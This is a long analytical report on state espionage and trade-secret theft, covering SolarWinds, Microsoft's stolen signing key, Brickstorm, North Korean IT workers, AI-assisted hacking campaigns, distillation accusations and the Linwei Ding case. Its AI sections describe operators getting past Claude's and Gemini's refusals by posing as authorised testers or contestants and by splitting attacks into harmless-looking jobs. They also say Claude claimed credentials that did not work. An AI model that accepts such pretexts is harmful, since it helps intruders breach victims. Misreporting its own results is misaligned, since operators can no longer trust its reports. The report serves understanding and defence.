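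That percentage comes from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and an organisation called CREATe, which IP-Watch's *How to Safeguard Trade Secrets* (2014) summarises. The study assumed that trade secret theft was about as large as other illicit activities, such as tax evasion, corruption and the drug trade, rather than adding up thefts. It looked at eight such activities and used the four that fell between 1% and 3% of GDP. Ciuriak and Ptashkina object that these activities have nothing in common with trade secret theft except being illegal. The United States spent about 2.5% of GDP on research and development, so the top of the range would mean that companies lost more each year than the whole country spent on research and development.

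Ciuriak and Ptashkina suggest about $2 billion a year instead. American retailers lose 1.62% of their stock to shoplifting, dishonest staff and similar causes. Applying that rate to the $129 billion that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019 gives $2.1 billion. This estimate is better reasoned but still rests on an analogy, and it is probably too low. A company whose files have been copied still has them, so it may not notice the theft as a shop would notice missing stock. The $129 billion also excludes secrets that owners refuse to license at any price.

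So two estimates of the same thing differ by a factor of at least about 90. Brookings (2016) observed that most such figures rest on very broad assumptions, "if there is any concrete data behind them at all". The figures still get repeated, for example in a UK government review that cited the 1% to 3% range while concluding that the evidence on trade secrets needed more work.

Studies of individual companies are more informative, though they disagree. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of attempted economic espionage, 129 of them attributed to China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue was about 40% lower than if it had kept pace with others in its industry. The 38 failed attempts had no such effect, which is good evidence that the thefts themselves caused the losses. But Searle and Vivian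 (2021), in *Surprisingly Small*, studied listed companies named as victims in American criminal cases and found only modest effects.

A 40% loss is hard to believe as an average for large companies with many products, and Kao and Tadepalli caution that publicly known cases may differ from the rest. Companies with poor security may also have had other problems. But the pattern of losses is plausible, since they were concentrated among victims that claimed the most damage and in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer.

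We could not infer the thief's gain from the victim's loss, even if we measured the loss correctly. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that Chinese exports rose to replace them. Chinese companies might have gained sales at home instead, which export figures would not include.

### How rarely anyone documents the use of stolen data

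ASPI's repository lists 16 campaigns as likely economic espionage, mostly Chinese but also Iranian, North Korean and Vietnamese. For 15 of them, ASPI records "no concrete evidence" that the stolen data helped companies in the thief's country, and for the other it says there is too little information to tell.

That last case has the clearest sign of use. Hackers at Iran's Mabna Institute took more than 31 terabytes from universities and other victims, and two websites sold stolen papers and logins to customers in Iran. The other 15 cases still score higher on this point because the data probably matched the thief's industrial policy. In one of them, the security company Cybereason reported that hackers stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, potentially worth trillions of dollars, from some 30 companies, but no known product has come from it.

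Someone may still have used the data. A company that benefits from stolen designs has good reason to hide it, and its engineers may not know where the designs came from. Historians learned what the Stasi's informants had achieved only because East Germany collapsed and left its files behind.

### When theft paid off

A theft saved the most time when it removed the thief's main obstacle. The Soviets had physicists and, eventually, plutonium, so stealing a proven bomb design saved them a year or two. East Germany's chipmakers had a sample of the chip they wanted but couldn't make millions of them. Soviet industry had the same problem so often that its acquisitions tended to lead to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017).

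A state also did better if it was close behind the victim technically, had engineers who knew what to ask for, and could buy the parts that were too hard to copy. A state willing to spend almost anything, as Stalin's was, could make up for some weaknesses. The technology also had to stay useful for as long as the copying took, which was more likely with a chemical process than with a computer.

Few of these conditions applied to the NSA's lost hacking tools, which worked once copied.

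## Intrusions into technology companies, 2020 to 2026

Several of the most serious state intrusions after 2020 were at companies whose products are widely used in other organizations' networks. The intruders took source code, signing keys and notes on unfixed flaws, mostly to break into the companies' customers rather than to build rival products. They therefore had little to learn before they could use what they stole, as with the NSA's lost tools.

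### The SolarWinds update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring large networks. By September 2019, hackers had gained access to the system SolarWinds used to build Orion from source code. CrowdStrike later found that a program the hackers installed there waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. Programmers who reread their own code would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its own certificate, which proves to a customer's computer that software comes from its maker, and began distributing it in March 2020.

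As many as 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the update containing the backdoor. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then sent the hackers information identifying the network it was on. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House official, said the hackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about 0.6% of the recipients. They presumably limited themselves to these because each further break-in made discovery more likely. They sometimes stole the certificate that a victim's server used to sign login tokens, which let them pose as any employee.

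FireEye, one of those companies, exposed the operation in December 2020. Its security team had called an employee about a second phone registered to receive the employee's login codes, and learned that the phone belonged to a stranger. The intruders had taken the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences. The Justice Department had nearly found them in May 2020. Wired reported in 2023 that the department had noticed odd traffic from an Orion server that month and asked for outside help, but SolarWinds' engineers could not find a flaw in their code. They were probably looking for a mistake, and the backdoor was not in their stored source files.

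Microsoft, also a victim, said on 31 December 2020 that the intruders had used an internal account to view source code, though the account could not change anything. In February 2021 it added that they had downloaded a few components of its cloud, email and device-management products, and had searched the code for passwords and keys. Microsoft played this down, saying that its defences assume attackers have already read its code. That is a sensible design assumption, but a thief who has the code can still find the remaining flaws faster. Nobody has publicly shown that these intruders used the code in this way.

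In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied it. The American government said it had high confidence but published little evidence. Microsoft now calls the group behind the campaign Midnight Blizzard, and others call it APT29 or Cozy Bear.

### Microsoft's signing key

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the provider issues a token, a short piece of data that the provider signs to show who the user is. Anyone with the signing key can forge tokens and get into accounts without a password. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. The group read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails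 from the State Department alone.

The best account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of American officials and industry experts. It describes two failures that made an old key so powerful. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft also had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. Together, these failures gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

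The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect programs opening mailboxes in unusual ways. It went off on 16 June. Although it had given false alarms before, the analysts investigated and told Microsoft the same day. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department, which did not have that licence, learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later and could not review what the intruders had done because nobody had kept the records.

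Microsoft has never established how or when the group got the key. Its 46 hypotheses included an insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the machine fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

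The most promising lead is an earlier intrusion by Storm-0558, which had infected the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, and in 2021 the group used the infected device to enter Microsoft's network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are connected, mainly because it knows of no others by the group, but it has no direct evidence. Microsoft also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. A key is only a few lines of text, so the group could have sent one out of the network in a single message, and the logs that might have recorded this were unlikely to exist years later.

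The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, partly because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. It accepted the judgement of several sources that Storm-0558 has ties to the Chinese government. It also reported that Google had linked at least one "entity" connected with the group to the hackers behind Operation Aurora and the theft of RSA's token secrets. The published evidence for that link is thin, but if the link is real, some of the same people have been trying to break into other companies' login systems since 2009.

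### Midnight Blizzard in Microsoft's email

In late November 2023, while the Board was still at work, Microsoft was attacked again by Midnight Blizzard, another group that had repeatedly broken into its systems. The group tried common passwords on a range of Microsoft accounts, making few enough attempts to avoid detection. One password worked on an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. The account gave the group control of a forgotten test application that still had broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. The hackers used the application to open the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff.

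According to Microsoft, the Midnight Blizzard hackers first searched for what the company knew about them. Microsoft discovered them on 12 January 2024, but by then they had plenty of email to search for credentials. In March, Microsoft said they had used what they found to access some source code repositories and internal systems, and that they had guessed passwords up to ten times as often in February as in January. Customers had also emailed passwords and keys to Microsoft, and in April the US government ordered federal agencies to replace any that the hackers might have seen.

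Microsoft lost source code to hackers who guessed a password, only months after a forged token had been used to break into its email service. Removing the hackers from Microsoft's mailboxes did not end the intrusion, because the emails they had stolen contained information they could use to get into other systems. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an earlier victim of the Cloud Hopper campaign, said in January 2024 that the group that guessed Microsoft's password had been in some of its own mailboxes since May 2023.

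### Brickstorm and F5

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign that Mandiant, by then part of Google, had been investigating since March 2025. The victims were mostly law firms, technology companies, online software providers and companies that do office work for other businesses. The intruders used a backdoor called Brickstorm and went undetected for an average of 393 days. APT1's average was 356 days, at a time when companies monitored their networks much less closely.

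The intrusions lasted so long mainly because the intruders hid on devices that companies often do not monitor. Most companies now run software on their laptops and servers that reports suspicious behaviour to the security team. That software does not run on many appliances, such as firewalls, remote-access devices and the machines that host virtual computers, because the manufacturer controls what can be installed. Companies often leave these devices off their inventories and do not collect their logs. An intruder on one of them can see a lot of traffic and is in a good position to capture administrators' passwords.

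The group was particularly interested in VMware servers, which run many virtual computers on one physical machine. At least twice it copied the virtual computers that held a company's passwords and searched the copies without switching them on, so the monitoring software inside never started. One copy existed for 28 minutes, according to a log that Mandiant published. The group also logged in to internal code stores with real credentials and downloaded repositories as ordinary compressed files. In some cases it read the email of developers and system administrators, and in others the email of people whose work mattered to Chinese economic or political interests.

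The group did not reuse a malware sample or a control address between victims. Lockheed's analysts had caught three attacks in 2009 because the sender kept using the same server and backdoor, but looking for such repetition would have failed here. The intruders could also see the defenders' activity. On one network, they installed a new backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent for months.

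Mandiant often could not tell how the group had got in, because the victims had deleted the relevant logs long before they discovered the intrusion. In at least one case, the group exploited a zero-day vulnerability. The average of 393 days is not directly comparable with the 122 days that Mandiant gave for espionage in *M-Trends 2026*, because the latter is a median across many groups, and a few very long intrusions can raise an average more than a median.

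Yoder and colleagues attribute the campaign to UNC5221 and related groups that they suspect of links to China. They say little about why, though they note that the attackers mostly copied virtual machines between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. Other companies treat UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as the same group, but Google does not.

Three weeks later, F5, a Seattle company whose appliances direct and filter traffic for many large companies and governments, announced a similar breach. It said that a state group had kept long-term access to the system where it developed BIG-IP, its main product, and had taken some of the source code, information about flaws it had not yet fixed, and a small share of customers' configuration details. F5 did not name a country, but Bloomberg reported that the company was blaming Chinese hackers, that they had been in its network for at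 least a year, and that F5 had given customers a guide to finding Brickstorm.

The list of flaws was probably the most useful thing stolen, since it spared the thieves the work of finding any. F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025 but, with the Justice Department's permission, did not announce it until 15 October. It published dozens of fixes with the announcement, and the US government gave federal agencies a week to install the most important ones. The company said that none of the stolen flaws was critical and that it knew of no attacks using them. Two security firms it had hired found no sign that the intruders had altered its software, so F5 seems to have avoided the kind of tampering that happened at SolarWinds.

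The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the theft of Microsoft's signing key, but the new American administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. The public may therefore learn less about the F5 breach than it did about the Microsoft theft.

### North Korean thieves and employees

North Korea's best-known hackers mostly steal money, but they have exploited suppliers and employees as skilfully as spies do. On 21 February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. Five days later the FBI blamed North Korea and called the hackers TraderTraitor.

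The hackers reached Bybit's reserves through Safe, whose software the exchange used to move them, without breaking into Bybit itself. Several Bybit managers had to approve each transfer. In early February the hackers infected the computer of one of Safe's developers, apparently by getting the developer to run a fake programming project. They stole temporary credentials from it that let them into Safe's cloud servers without the second login step. They then changed the code of Safe's website so that it behaved differently only when Bybit used it. Bybit's managers saw a routine transfer on their screens and approved it, but what they signed gave the hackers control of the reserves. Within minutes the hackers put the original code back.

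The hackers were as selective as those behind SolarWinds, since anyone else who used the site received legitimate code. Requiring several people to approve a transfer did not help, because they all relied on the same supplier to show them what they were approving. In 2026 the same group, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet, entered an Indian IT provider through an engineer's MacBook, according to The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (2026). The engineer ran the systems on which developers build and release software, which made his laptop a useful entry point.

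North Korea has also placed thousands of its programmers in remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or borrowed identities, and most of their salaries go to the state. American accomplices receive the company laptops and keep them running at home, so the programmers appear to be in the United States. Christina Chapman, who ran one of these "laptop farms" in Arizona, helped North Koreans get work at more than 300 companies and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. KnowBe4, a security-training company, hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, and caught him only when he started installing malware on his company laptop.

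Most of the North Korean IT workers seem to want the salary, but they have the same access as any other programmer. Xu Yanjun needed weeks of dinners to get one laptop infected in Suzhou, whereas these companies sent an agent a laptop and paid him. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some workers had copied their employers' code to personal accounts and threatened to publish it. In June 2025 American prosecutors said a worker had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Microsoft reported the same month that the workers were using AI to put their own faces on stolen identity documents and were experimenting with voice-changing software.

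### Other intrusions made public in 2026

In August 2026 American officials said that Chinese hackers had breached the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA (Kelly, 2026, *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*). The FBI calls the group QTFY. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), it worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army, and it had operated since May 2018. It built its own system for scanning the internet for weak machines and another for hiding its traffic, and in September 2024 it broke into US Department of Energy laboratories. The group had been working for eight years by the time the US government seized the web addresses that both systems depended on.

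Hackers have continued to hide in services that companies have to trust. *GitHub History Exposes Two Years of Chinese Espionage Orders* (Arghire, 2026) describes how Chinese-speaking spies used public GitHub pages to control backdoors in 23 countries. An infected computer's traffic to GitHub looks like a programmer's normal traffic. But GitHub keeps old versions of files, so investigators were able to recover two years of the group's instructions. *Russian APT Poses as Employee of Hacked Firm* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Russian group Star Blizzard stole data and identities from one American organisation in late 2025 and used them to deceive and break into a second.

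The German software company SAP confirmed an intrusion in November 2026. Hackers had reportedly stolen employees' GitHub login tokens, then copied and changed source code (Antoniuk, 2026, *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach*). SAP said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' business data, but that does not show whether any altered code reached customers. Nobody has publicly linked the intruders to a state, and Jones (2026), in *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code*, describes their origin and motives as unknown.

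### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

State hackers were using AI models by early 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used the models for routine tasks like research, translation and help with short programs.

The American AI developer Anthropic made the first detailed claim of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. In mid-September 2025 it noticed that someone was using Claude Code, a version of its model that can run commands and write programs, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

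A human operator chose the target. Software the group had written then split the attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which scanned the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and each job looked harmless on its own. They used mostly free, widely available hacking tools.

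Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few points, for example to approve an exploit or decide which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times go together and the longest times go together, Claude worked for 18 to 30 minutes for each minute of human attention. The human share of the time would then be around 3 to 5%, well below the 10 to 20% Anthropic gives for human effort, so Anthropic's estimate is evidently not based on time. The report does not define what Anthropic counted.

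Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all of its output, which must have used up some of the time they saved.

Outside experts criticized Anthropic's report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that investigators normally share. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, doubted that the attackers could get results from these models that nobody else was getting. China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

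Beaumont's criticism is the most serious, because without network addresses or file fingerprints, other companies could not check whether the group had also attacked them. Outsiders also could not test the attribution, for which Anthropic gave no evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was powerful. Tentler's doubt is less convincing now that other companies have described similar operations. Murray wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even someone who considered AI hacking "lame" would be foolish to assume it would stay that way.

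### Attackers' use of AI in 2026

In November 2025 Google reported that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that queried a language model for commands to run. It was the first time Google had seen malware do this in a real operation. Google also described a Chinese user who got help from its model, Gemini, by pretending to be in a hacking competition. As of February 2026, Google still had not seen any state group achieve a breakthrough with AI.

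By August the Israeli security company Dream had described an early July attack on Taiwan's government, a case that did not depend on an AI developer's account. According to Lee, up to eight AI agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers had told the model that this was an authorised test, the same trick that had worked on Claude. Dream could not tell which model they had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems but did not say who was responsible.

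Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group whose work fits earlier public reports on Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, European defence or drones. Its most important innovation was using AI agents to avoid detection. The agents tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until none of them recognised it. Defenders used to gain some time when they identified a tool, because attackers had to pay someone to replace it, but this group could replace its tools at almost no cost.

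The same group stole a drone maker's complete software kit for a vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, and details of an unannounced model. Claude presumably did some of the analysis, since Anthropic could see it happening. The work was very quick compared with that of Su Bin, who had needed years and experts in China to sort through Boeing's files, but the group still had no factory. In July, Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods, taking over hotel wifi to infect guests' devices.

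Other reports are less specific. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, said that Chinese state groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other freely available models. The number of attacks is weak evidence of how many succeeded, and a company that sells protection from them has reason to stress the increase. *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers only suspected the hacker of writing his tools with a language model.

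The published cases probably leave out the most careful users of AI. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and it can close their accounts. A group that runs DeepSeek on its own computers avoids both. Lee argues that Chinese models are attractive to hackers because the companies that make them do not publish reports on misuse.

AI also weakens some of the evidence that investigators use for attribution. A previously unseen custom backdoor used to suggest a group with skilled programmers and time, but Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. In another of its cases, for example, a Chinese-speaking group in Changsha attacked about fifty organisations and searched continuously for zero-days, and two of its members were undergraduates. Anthropic did not name a state sponsor, and most of the group's hands-on break-ins were at Chinese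 organisations, which is unusual for foreign espionage.

### What cheaper flaw-finding changes

The Changsha group loaded the software of network appliances into a tool that turns compiled programs back into readable code. AI agents then looked for likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on the group's own copies of the product. Anthropic reports that one of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some were probably false alarms, but finding even one good flaw in such devices used to require rare and expensive specialists. The Brickstorm intruders hid in the same kind of device for over a year.

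This makes secrecy a weaker defence. The group worked from finished software that any customer has, not from stolen source code. Source code still makes searching for flaws easier, and F5's list of known flaws would have made the search unnecessary, but a company can no longer expect an attacker without either to be much slower.

Defenders can run the same search, and they have some advantages. A manufacturer has the source code and the people who wrote it, can look for flaws before it releases a product, and can fix each one for every customer at once. This has already worked. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program used in billions of devices, that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use, and the developers fixed it before the attackers could use it.

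However, an attacker needs only one working flaw, while the manufacturer has to find them all and persuade customers to install the fixes. Attackers can also learn what an update fixed by comparing the old version with the new one, and AI makes this comparison faster too. Appliances often go a long time without fixes, since updating one can mean taking a whole office offline, and some old models no longer get updates. So easier flaw-finding probably helps attackers most in the next few years, when there is a lot of old code to search, and helps defenders more later, if they fix what they find.

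In August 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations took a similar view in an open letter, which described a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Many of the signatories are well informed but have a commercial interest in the issue, because they sell the models that make flaws easier to find or products that protect against them.

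Better code would not have stopped several of the intrusions in this period. Midnight Blizzard guessed the password to an account that should have been deleted, and the intruder at KnowBe4 gained access by being hired as an employee.

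## AI developers as targets, 2023 to 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders and employees have taken other things from AI developers, including design discussions, hardware documents and millions of model answers. Few of these incidents have a firm public link to a state. The incident that most resembles an ordinary state operation involved a small batch of emails.

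### The SugarGh0st emails

In May 2024 the American security company Proofpoint described an email campaign against people who worked on AI in American companies, universities and government. Proofpoint had found fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected with one leading AI organisation, which it did not name. The sender used a free webmail account, claimed to have a problem with an AI tool, and attached a compressed file. Opening the file's contents would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets someone else control the computer.

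That October, OpenAI said that a "suspected China-based" group called SweetSpecter had sent similar emails to OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help with errors. OpenAI learned of the emails from an outside tip and said its existing controls had kept them out of corporate inboxes. The group had also written to employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters do not cover, but OpenAI reported no successful infection. This was probably the same campaign that Proofpoint had described, since the malware and the pretext matched.

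The evidence for a Chinese group is moderate, and no one has publicly named an agency behind it. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an old program that Chinese-speaking hackers have long favoured but anyone can get. Cisco's researchers found it in 2023 in attacks on Uzbekistan's foreign ministry and on South Koreans, and had low confidence that its users spoke Chinese. The choice of targets is stronger evidence, because few criminals would be interested in both Uzbek diplomats and American AI experts. The attackers used the same method that APT1 had used since 2006.

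### How distillation differs from stealing weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and adjusts the student until it gives similar ones. Training reduces the sum of −log *q*(*y* | *x*) over all the collected pairs, where *q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer *y* to question *x*. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

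A developer distilling its own model can also copy the probabilities that model gave to every alternative answer, which hold much more information than the answer alone. An outside customer usually gets only the text. Answers that include the model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for training, so several American developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model, including abilities they had never thought to test. They could run it where its developer could not see them and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Someone who distills the model gets an approximation, limited mostly to the subjects they asked about, and needs a good model of their own to start from. They cannot copy a model that its developer has never let outsiders use. They also have to keep sending the model questions, and the developer can log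 those questions and close the accounts that send them.

Distillers therefore do not need to break into a network. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. Neither company sells its service in China.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which would not look odd for a busy programmer, so Anthropic had to recognise that the accounts were working together. It also reported that when it released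 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies bought access through several cloud providers at once and through unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. The agencies also said MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

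The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered or paid for them. The companies had obvious commercial reasons to distil better models whether or not any official knew.

The advisory also has gaps and mistakes. It lists the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied and the skills they were after, but does not explain how the agencies know. It says DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the outputs of twelve American models, but most of those came out after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions with the same names, but even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away for anyone to use. These mistakes are a reason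 not to rely on the advisory for details, but they do not show that the accusation is false, and Anthropic's account records are good evidence that large-scale distillation took place.

Its most important claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". The published numbers are not enough to confirm or refute this. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would have added less than 0.1%. But a student model can learn far more from a frontier model's worked solution than from a typical web page of the same length, and developers need relatively few such examples late in training. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes one such stage with about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek would usefully add to a set of that size but not replace it, though Anthropic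 could count only what it detected on its own service. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would far exceed such a set.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July 2026, according to a Reuters report that November. The report quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Their view seems closer to the truth, because a company with only another model's answers would still need engineers, chips and a base model to make use of them.

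The agencies recommended that American developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information by early April. Altering answers could make distillation less worthwhile, but a developer that mistook an honest customer for a distiller would secretly degrade answers the customer had paid for.

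### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. His is the best-documented case of theft from an AI developer, because prosecutors had to show a jury how he did it.

According to The Wire China, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded these to his personal Google Drive. He uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022, the month he first spoke to the head of a Beijing start-up that later offered him a job as chief technology officer. By the time he stopped in April 2023, he had uploaded 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said that 105 of these, with 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets.

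The AI secrets that a former Google engineer was found guilty of stealing concerned hardware and the software that runs it, not model weights. They covered Google's own AI chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*.

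Google had software to detect this kind of copying, but it relied partly on details such as a document's author and original folder. Ding's files lacked those details because he had pasted the contents into new notes. His activity was also hard to spot among all the uploads and downloads the software recorded, about six million a day and roughly two billion over the eleven months he was copying files.

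Google came close to finding out in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about other employees, and suspected that he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on video. Ding, who was in China raising money for his own company, denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. An intern had been swiping Ding's badge at the office for him, and Google had not noticed that his laptop was connecting from China.

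Later that month someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented to investors in Beijing. He had told them his company would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google cut off his access within about an hour of the tip and soon found the rest of the uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

An outsider exposed this theft, as happened with many of the network intrusions. Access inside Google was also still broad. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but the number of people with access helps explain why a mid-level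 engineer's reading attracted no attention.

### Why the link to the Chinese state failed

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the seven espionage counts and let the trade-secret convictions stand.

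Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The government need not have asked for the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria ruled this way when Ding tried to have the charges dismissed, and another court had said the same in Xiaoqing Zheng's case, which involved turbine secrets. Prosecutors therefore did not need to find a Chinese intelligence officer directing Ding, and they did not find one.

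They did have plenty of evidence that he sought business with the state. In the autumn of 2023 he told his investor that a state-owned company in Shanghai had offered to invest 10 million yuan in his start-up, Zhisuan. His presentation listed a state-owned supercomputer maker among its prospective customers. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

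The order of events was a problem for the prosecution, because Ding finished uploading in April 2023 and the evidence about state customers began that September. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* quotes Chhabria as saying it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors replied that he was planning to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, and that he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer in December 2023, when he was clearly courting state customers. But Chhabria found that they had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

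The judge wrote in a June order that there was "overwhelming evidence" that former Google engineer Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The evidence about any intent to benefit the Chinese state suggested only that Ding later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

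The ruling makes sense as law, but it leaves a gap that a state could benefit from. On this reading, an engineer who takes files for his own career and looks for a government customer six months later has not committed economic espionage, although the government might still end up with the files. Su Bin and i-Soon also looked for buyers after a theft.

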